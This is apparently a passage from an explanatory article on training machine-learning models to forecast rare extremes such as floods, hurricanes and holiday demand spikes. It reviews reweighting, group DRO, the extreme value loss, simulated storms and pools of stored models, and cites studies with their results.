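Flood forecasters disagree about extrapolation too. Many use LSTM networks, the type Uber used for holidays, to predict a river's flow from recent weather. Frame and colleagues (2022) trained such networks without the largest floods and found that the networks still predicted large floods well. But Baste and colleagues (2025) found that such networks' predictions level off as rain gets heavier.

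The design of an LSTM makes some leveling off unavoidable. In its usual form, the network calculates the flow from a list of internal values, h₁ to hₙ:

flow = b + w₁ × h₁ + … + wₙ × hₙ.

Each h is a number between 0 and 1 multiplied by a number between −1 and 1, so it always lies between −1 and 1. However hard it rains, the flow can never exceed

b + |w₁| + … + |wₙ|.

The network learns b and the weights w during training. If these values cap its output at 120 units, it can predict a flood of 90 even if the largest flood in its training data was 60, but it can't predict one of 150. The real limit may be lower, because real weather may never push every h to its extreme at once.

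The two studies tested different parts of this range. Frame and colleagues withheld real floods from training, which may all have been below the ceiling. Baste and colleagues gave the network artificial storms of increasing intensity, which can go far beyond anything on record. These storms can reveal the ceiling, but nobody has measured the floods they would cause, so the network's predictions have to be checked against another model or knowledge of how rivers behave.

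The choice of which floods to withhold also affects the test. If testers remove the largest floods for each river separately, a network trained on many rivers may still train on floods of the same size, because a record flood on a dry river can be smaller, relative to the area the river drains, than an ordinary flood on a wet one. The network could then learn from the wet river, as GraphCast learned about Dubai from storms elsewhere.

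Hurricane Harvey in 2017 is a more limited test. *High Temporal Resolution Rainfall Runoff Modelling Using Long-Short-Term-Memory (LSTM) Networks* (2020) reports that an LSTM predicted Harvey's flood well, although it was trained mostly on low flows. The result depended on choosing suitable rain gauges and limiting how closely the network could fit its training data. A team that makes these choices by checking them against Harvey can no longer use the storm as an independent test.

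### Adding physics

Physical rules seem an obvious remedy, because they hold for storms of any strength. In a tropical cyclone, the inward push of the pressure must roughly balance the forces that push the rotating air outward:

g × (change in Z per unit of r) = V² / r + f × V.

Here V is the wind speed around the center, r is the distance from the center, g is gravity, Z is the height of a constant-pressure surface, and f is the effect of the Earth's rotation. A designer could add a penalty to the training error whenever a forecast violates this balance.

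Sun and colleagues checked whether the balance held in FourCastNet's storms. It did not hold within about 200 km of the center, whether or not the training data included strong storms. The version trained with strong storms still forecast Category 5 storms much better, so the missing balance can't be the main reason the other version failed. Enforcing the balance might make the storms more realistic without making them strong enough.

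Better evidence supports combining the two types of model. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, Messori and colleagues cite a study that used Pangu-Weather's forecasts as the boundary conditions for a detailed physics-based model of the region. Forecasts of 400 mm of rainfall were useful up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with up to three days when the boundary conditions came from a physics-based global model. The AI model supplied the large-scale weather, which it predicts well, and the regional model calculated the intense rain. This is one event, but their review reports improvements from many kinds of combination.

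### Simulating storms that never happened

The cyclone experiment suggests a more direct remedy, adding the missing storms to the training data. AI models could generate these storms quickly, but Sun and colleagues warn that nobody has shown such models producing realistic extremes beyond their own training data. They consider physics-based simulations more promising.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, start from a real storm and change the weather that preceded it. They use a differentiable weather model, which lets a computer calculate how a small change to each starting value would affect the result. The method works as follows:

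1. Run the model from the conditions before the storm.
2. Measure how far the result is from the desired extreme.
3. Adjust the starting values slightly in the direction that reduces this distance.
4. Repeat until the storm is extreme enough.

Small changes gave Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012. The altered storm's pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. The method produced similar storms from four other hurricanes.

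This shows that such a storm is possible, at least in the model, but not how likely it is. Adding hundreds of altered versions of Fiona to the training data could make a model predict such storms too often.

Rare-event sampling produces extremes and estimates their probability at the same time. Suppose researchers want a heat wave with a return period of 1,000 years. Ordinary simulation would need about 10,000 simulated years to produce ten. The researchers can instead define two milestones on the way to the heat wave, such as dry soil in June and a stationary high-pressure area in July, and choose them so that about one run in ten gets from each stage to the next. They start 100 runs and keep the ten or so that reach the first milestone. They copy each of these ten times with tiny changes, continue, and do the same at the second milestone. After about 300 partial runs, roughly ten reach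 the extreme, with an estimated probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000.

The ten heat waves aren't fully independent, because some of them began as copies of the same run. The method also wastes computation if the milestones are poor predictors of the heat wave. An AI model can quickly estimate which runs are most likely to become extreme, while the physics-based model does the simulation. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) applies this combination to PlaSim, a climate model.

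*Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events* (Hassanzadeh, 2026) reports that the combination closely reproduced the return periods from much longer simulations with a fraction of the computation. It also reports that retraining an AI model on just a few of the simulated extremes enabled it to forecast such events accurately. The conference abstract gives no error figures, and success in a simulated climate doesn't guarantee success in the real one, because the physics-based model has its own errors.

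Researchers could check this by extending the cyclone experiment. They could add simulated strong storms to the training data of the FourCastNet version trained without strong storms, then have it forecast the same 20 Category 5 storms. The version trained on all the real storms would show how much improvement to hope for. If the new forecasts of Hurricane Lee still stopped near 980 hPa, the simulated storms would not be a good enough substitute for real ones.

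## Training methods that give rare events more weight or recall them

Simulated storms can add to a weather model's training data, but no physics-based simulator exists for Thanksgiving orders. Researchers who study distribution shift have mostly tried to make better use of existing examples. They give rare examples more weight during training, or they store what a model learned under unusual conditions and reuse it when those conditions return. Most of the tests use photographs or benchmark series, in which the rare group has dozens or thousands of examples rather than three.

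### Three Thanksgivings counted 365 times

The simplest method, reweighting, multiplies each day's error by a weight w:

weighted loss = Σ w × (y − ŷ)² / Σ w.

If each of three Thanksgivings gets a weight of 365 and each of the other 1,092 days a weight of 1, the Thanksgivings make up about half of the total weight. The model then can't reach a low training loss while getting them badly wrong.

The model still has only three Thanksgivings to learn from. If it has a separate coefficient for the holiday, the best estimate is essentially the average of the three years, and giving all three the same weight doesn't change that average. The 95% interval stays at about 25 points on either side. Software that treats the weights as counts of real days would calculate the interval from 1,095 independent Thanksgivings and report 0.6 points instead.

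Weights matter when a model makes the same forecast for different events. DoorDash's decision tree forecast a 35% fall in orders for every holiday. Giving Thanksgiving a weight of 365 would change that shared forecast to a fall of almost 50%. This would fix the Thanksgiving forecast but raise the error on the Fourth of July from 10 orders to 25.

Heavy weights also remove the protection against flukes. In the earlier Prophet example, counting each of the three Thanksgivings 365 times raises the weight on their average from 75% to 99.9%. If a snowstorm in one of those years shifted the average, almost all of that shift carries into the forecast.

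### Why weights fade in large networks

Giving some training examples more weight may end up having almost no effect on a large neural network. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. The weights ranged from 256:1 in favor of one animal to 256:1 in favor of the other. They changed the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted versions agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point.

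The networks could fit every training example, which leaves weights little to act on. With squared errors, a perfect fit makes the weighted error 365 × 0 = 0. In classification the error never quite reaches zero. For a correctly classified example it is roughly e^(−m), where m measures how far the example lies on the right side of the boundary. A weight of 256 changes this to

256 × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 5.5)),

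which is the same as moving the example 5.5 units closer to the boundary. Training keeps increasing m, and once m is in the hundreds, 5.5 units hardly matter. The boundary then depends on where the nearest examples lie and not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of the effect.

Byrd and Lipton restored some of the effect of weighting with an L2 penalty, which discourages large coefficients and so keeps m small. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore it. The penalty is an awkward remedy because the effect of a 365-fold weight then depends on the penalty's strength, which teams usually choose for other reasons. Leaving out examples of one animal did change the predictions, but balancing three Thanksgivings against ordinary days that way would leave only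 six days of training data.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. The designer divides the data into groups, and training looks for the model that minimizes

max over groups g of (average loss in group g).

The algorithm gives each group a share of the training effort. In each round, it multiplies each group's share by exp(step × loss), then rescales the shares to add up to 1. If ordinary days and holidays start with equal shares and have losses of 0.1 and 1.1, one round with a step of 1 raises the holidays' share to 73%.

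*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested this on three tasks, each with a misleading clue. In the bird task, most waterbirds appear in front of water, and only 56 of 4,795 training pictures show one on land. In the hair-color task, only 1,387 of 162,770 pictures show blond men. In the language task, which is to judge how two sentences relate, the smallest group has 1,521 of 206,175 examples. The table gives accuracy on new data as average / worst group.

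| Training | Birds | Hair color | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% / 60% | 95% / 41% | 83% / 66% |
| Group DRO | 97% / 77% | 95% / 41% | 82% / 66% |
| Ordinary, strong L2 penalty | 96% / 21% | 96% / 38% | – |
| Group DRO, strong L2 penalty | 97% / 85% | 94% / 87% | – |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 94% / 7% | 95% / 25% | 83% / 66% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93% / 86% | 92% / 88% | 81% / 78% |

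Without strong regularization, meaning limits on how closely a model can fit its data, group DRO helped only in the bird task. The networks got nearly every training example right, so no group had a high loss for the method to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues then raised the L2 penalty by a factor of 1,000 for hair color and 10,000 for birds, which forced the networks to make some errors. Ordinary training made those errors mostly on the rare group. In the bird task, it got only 36% of that group's training pictures right, compared with 97.5% for group DRO, and most of group DRO's accuracy carried over to new pictures.

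The team also made the algorithm fit small groups more closely by adding C / √n to the loss of a group with n examples. With the strong penalty, this raised the worst-group accuracy for birds from 85% to 91%, while the average fell from 97% to 94%. The rule is doubtful for a model trained on only three Thanksgivings, because it would push hardest for a close fit in the smallest groups, where a close fit mostly reproduces chance variation.

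Group DRO's lead was smaller in later comparisons. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested it on the same three tasks and a fourth, spotting toxic comments. Group DRO averaged 80.5% accuracy on the worst groups, compared with 78.8% for discarding examples until all groups were the same size and 78.4% for fixed weights. Its whole advantage over discarding came from the language task; on the other three, discarding averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, and discarding was seven times faster.

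Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels mattered most for choosing between trained versions of a model. When they chose by average accuracy, without the labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A team with data from three Thanksgivings would therefore need to keep at least one out of training to choose a model, and one is too few to choose reliably.

More recent work allows for rare examples that are themselves unrepresentative. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) builds benchmarks in which the rare group changes between training and testing. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports that group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on income data from 8% to 56%, and that a version that allows for uncertainty within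 each group reached 61%, though the margins of error for the two methods overlap. One of the small groups in that data still had 555 people.

### The extreme value loss

Ding, Zhang and colleagues changed the loss itself. In *Modeling Extreme Events in Time Series Prediction* (2019), they argued that neural networks forecast extremes badly because they train on squared error. Minimizing squared error amounts to assuming that errors follow a bell curve, which gives very large values too little probability.

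They added a second output u, the predicted chance of an extreme, and trained it with the extreme value loss. With v equal to 1 if an extreme happened and 0 if not, the loss is

−β₀ × (1 − u/γ)^γ × v × log(u) − β₁ × (1 − (1 − u)/γ)^γ × (1 − v) × log(1 − u).

Here β₀ is the share of normal events in the data and β₁ the share of extreme events. If 5% of events are extreme, the loss for giving a 10% chance to an extreme event that happens is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times the loss for giving a 90% chance to one that doesn't. So a large part of the method is ordinary reweighting. The factors with γ reduce the loss when the model is confident and right.

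The method is only loosely connected to extreme value theory, which banks use to extrapolate losses. The parameter γ is supposed to describe the tail of the data, but Ding and colleagues tried several values and settled on about 2. In the banks' formula, this corresponds to a shape ξ of about −0.5, which describes data with a fixed maximum. Their argument is about heavy tails, which need a ξ above zero. *Extreme Precipitation Nowcasting using Transformer-based Generative Models* (2024) also points out that Ding and colleagues used the distribution for maxima instead of the generalized Pareto distribution for values above a threshold.

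The system also has a memory. For each forecast, it draws 80 random 50-step stretches of the past and records whether an extreme followed each one. It then averages these records, giving more weight to stretches that resemble the current situation. If 70% of the weight falls on stretches followed by upward extremes and the rest on stretches followed by normal values, the memory's output is 0.7, and the system raises its forecast accordingly. This works only if extremes are fairly common. With three Thanksgivings in 1,095 days, 80 random draws would miss all three about 80% of the time.

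The table gives the root-mean-square errors. The GRU is a network similar to the LSTM, and the climate data are greenhouse gas measurements.

| Model | Climate | Share prices | Synthetic series |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.174 | 0.223 | 0.0053 |
| Memory with a standard classification loss | 0.181 | 0.197 | 0.0036 |
| Memory with the extreme value loss | 0.125 | 0.168 | 0.0025 |

The new loss clearly helped, but the results don't show that squared error was the underlying problem. The score in the table is also based on squared error, over all time steps, so if squared error were the wrong goal, giving it up should have made the score worse. The extra task probably helped the network find useful patterns. The team also didn't compare its loss with a standard classification loss that weights extremes by their rarity, so we don't know how much extreme value theory contributed.

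Models trained on squared error forecast extremes too low mainly when the inputs don't show that one is coming. Suppose sales are 300 on sale days and 100 on all others. If a column marks the sale days, squared error is lowest when the model forecasts 300 and 100, so it doesn't rule out extreme forecasts. If the spikes instead come at random on one day in ten, the best forecast is 120 every day, because squared error favors the average outcome, as *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) explains. Giving the spikes nine times the weight raises that forecast to 200 every day, but the model still can't predict when the next spike will come.

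The follow-up *Enhancing Time Series Predictors with Generalized Extreme Value Loss* (2021) repeats the claim about squared error. Since then, tests of other losses have mostly found a trade-off:

- **Ship motion:** *Learning Response-Statistic Shifts and Parametric Roll Episodes from Wave--Vessel Time Series* (2026) reports that squared error usually gave the best average accuracy, while losses that emphasize large movements gave up some of it for a better tail.
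- **Strong winds:** Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, made the stated probabilities of extreme winds more reliable, but those of common winds became less so.
- **Marine heatwaves:** *A Study on Monthly Marine Heatwave Forecasts in New Zealand* (2025) found that weighted squared error detected heatwaves only slightly better than the unweighted kind, and advises against it for forecasts several months ahead.

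### Storing old models and bringing them back

In recurring concept drift, an old relation between inputs and outcomes returns. A model that has kept updating may by then have lost what it learned about that relation, as the French electricity filter did with winter. One remedy is to keep a separate model for each condition and update only the one in use.

Zhan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Evolution Pool*, built such a system. It works as follows:

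1. Summarize the most recent data by its mean and standard deviation.
2. Find the stored model with the most similar summary.
3. If the recent mean is within three standard deviations of that model's usual mean, use the model. Otherwise copy it and start a new one for the new condition.
4. When the outcomes arrive, update only the model that made the forecast. Skip the update if the outcomes themselves seem to come from a different condition.
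5. Delete any model whose idle time exceeds 1.5 times the number of forecasts it has made.

A new model must also see 15 examples before it can give rise to another.

Recognition takes time because the summary covers a stretch of past data. Suppose hourly orders are normally 100 and fall to 50 throughout Thanksgiving, and the summary covers the last 60 hours. The average then falls by 0.83 an hour. If the stored Thanksgiving model has an average of 80, the system switches to it when the recent average drops below 90, which happens at noon. Because the low hours stay in the summary after the holiday, a system that compared only averages would use the Thanksgiving model for the last 12 hours of Thanksgiving and wrongly keep it for another 48, until the end of Saturday.

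With a shorter summary, the system would react faster but mistake more ordinary dips for Thanksgiving. A blackout that halves orders could have the same mean and standard deviation as Thanksgiving. False recognition is especially harmful when the real event is rare. If the system wrongly recognizes Thanksgiving on 1% of ordinary days, it will do so about 11 times in three years, a period with only three real Thanksgivings. In their mathematical analysis, Zhan and colleagues assume that the conditions are easy to tell apart and therefore treat such errors as negligible.

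Deleting old models is also a problem. With one forecast a day, a model for France's eight-week lockdown would be deleted 12 weeks after the lockdown ended, before the second one that autumn. A Thanksgiving model would last two days. Zhan and colleagues advise a higher threshold for yearly events and suggest moving old models to disk. Their results support keeping old models, because turning deletion off raised the average error by less than 1%.

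The pool lowered the error in 47 of 56 combinations of model and dataset, by 3.5% on average over all 56. The largest reduction, 24%, was for a convolutional network on exchange rates. But a different network without the pool had a lower error on the same data, 0.295 against 0.412, so choosing a better model mattered more than adding the pool. The pool made no difference on road traffic because it never started a new model.

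These experiments don't test rare events, because the recurring conditions were mostly daily and seasonal cycles. Two of the eight datasets cover only 150 days, which is too short for any yearly event to recur.

### With eight examples

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, ran one of the few direct tests with fewer than ten examples. They made eight small image datasets in which each rare group had eight pictures for training and two for choosing between versions of the model. The table shows their results averaged over the eight datasets.

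| Method | Average accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64% | 19% |
| Retraining the last layer on equal groups | 67% | 31% |
| Group DRO | 70% | 46% |
| Penalty for using the misleading feature | 79% | 60% |
| Generated pictures checked by a teacher | 84% | 63% |

Retraining the last layer achieved little, mainly because the networks usually classified all the retraining pictures correctly already. But on a medical dataset with 93 training pictures in the smallest group, it raised worst-group accuracy from 48% to 71%. When the smallest group had eight training pictures, Group DRO did better than last-layer retraining, but its results were erratic. In one version of a task about smiling faces, its worst-group accuracy was 5% with the true group labels and 41% with less accurate ones.

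Delzer and Bender suspect that such swings occur because the choice is based on only two pictures per rare group. If a model is right 60% of the time on a rare group, it has a 36% chance of getting both pictures right and a 16% chance of getting both wrong.

The most accurate method used outside information from a teacher, a model trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert. The method altered pictures until the network changed its answer, and the teacher then judged whether the correct answer had changed too. An expert can label an altered photograph, but nobody knows how many orders a hypothetical Thanksgiving would bring. For weather, simulated extremes could provide the outside information.

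The live systems described earlier use simpler forms of these ideas. Alibaba retrained its advertising model on similar past promotions and reweighted them, and banks keep an old crisis in their calculations through stressed VaR. Newer research also uses group DRO. For example, *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies it to a language model's training questions, grouped by difficulty. The experiments on group DRO, the extreme value loss and the pool of stored models all used existing datasets rather than live systems.

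Moderate weights are closer to everyday use. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) describes HRRRCast, an AI weather model trained with up to three times as much weight on rare, intense rain as on common conditions. Its developers capped the weight because unlimited weights can destabilize training or produce unrealistically strong storms.
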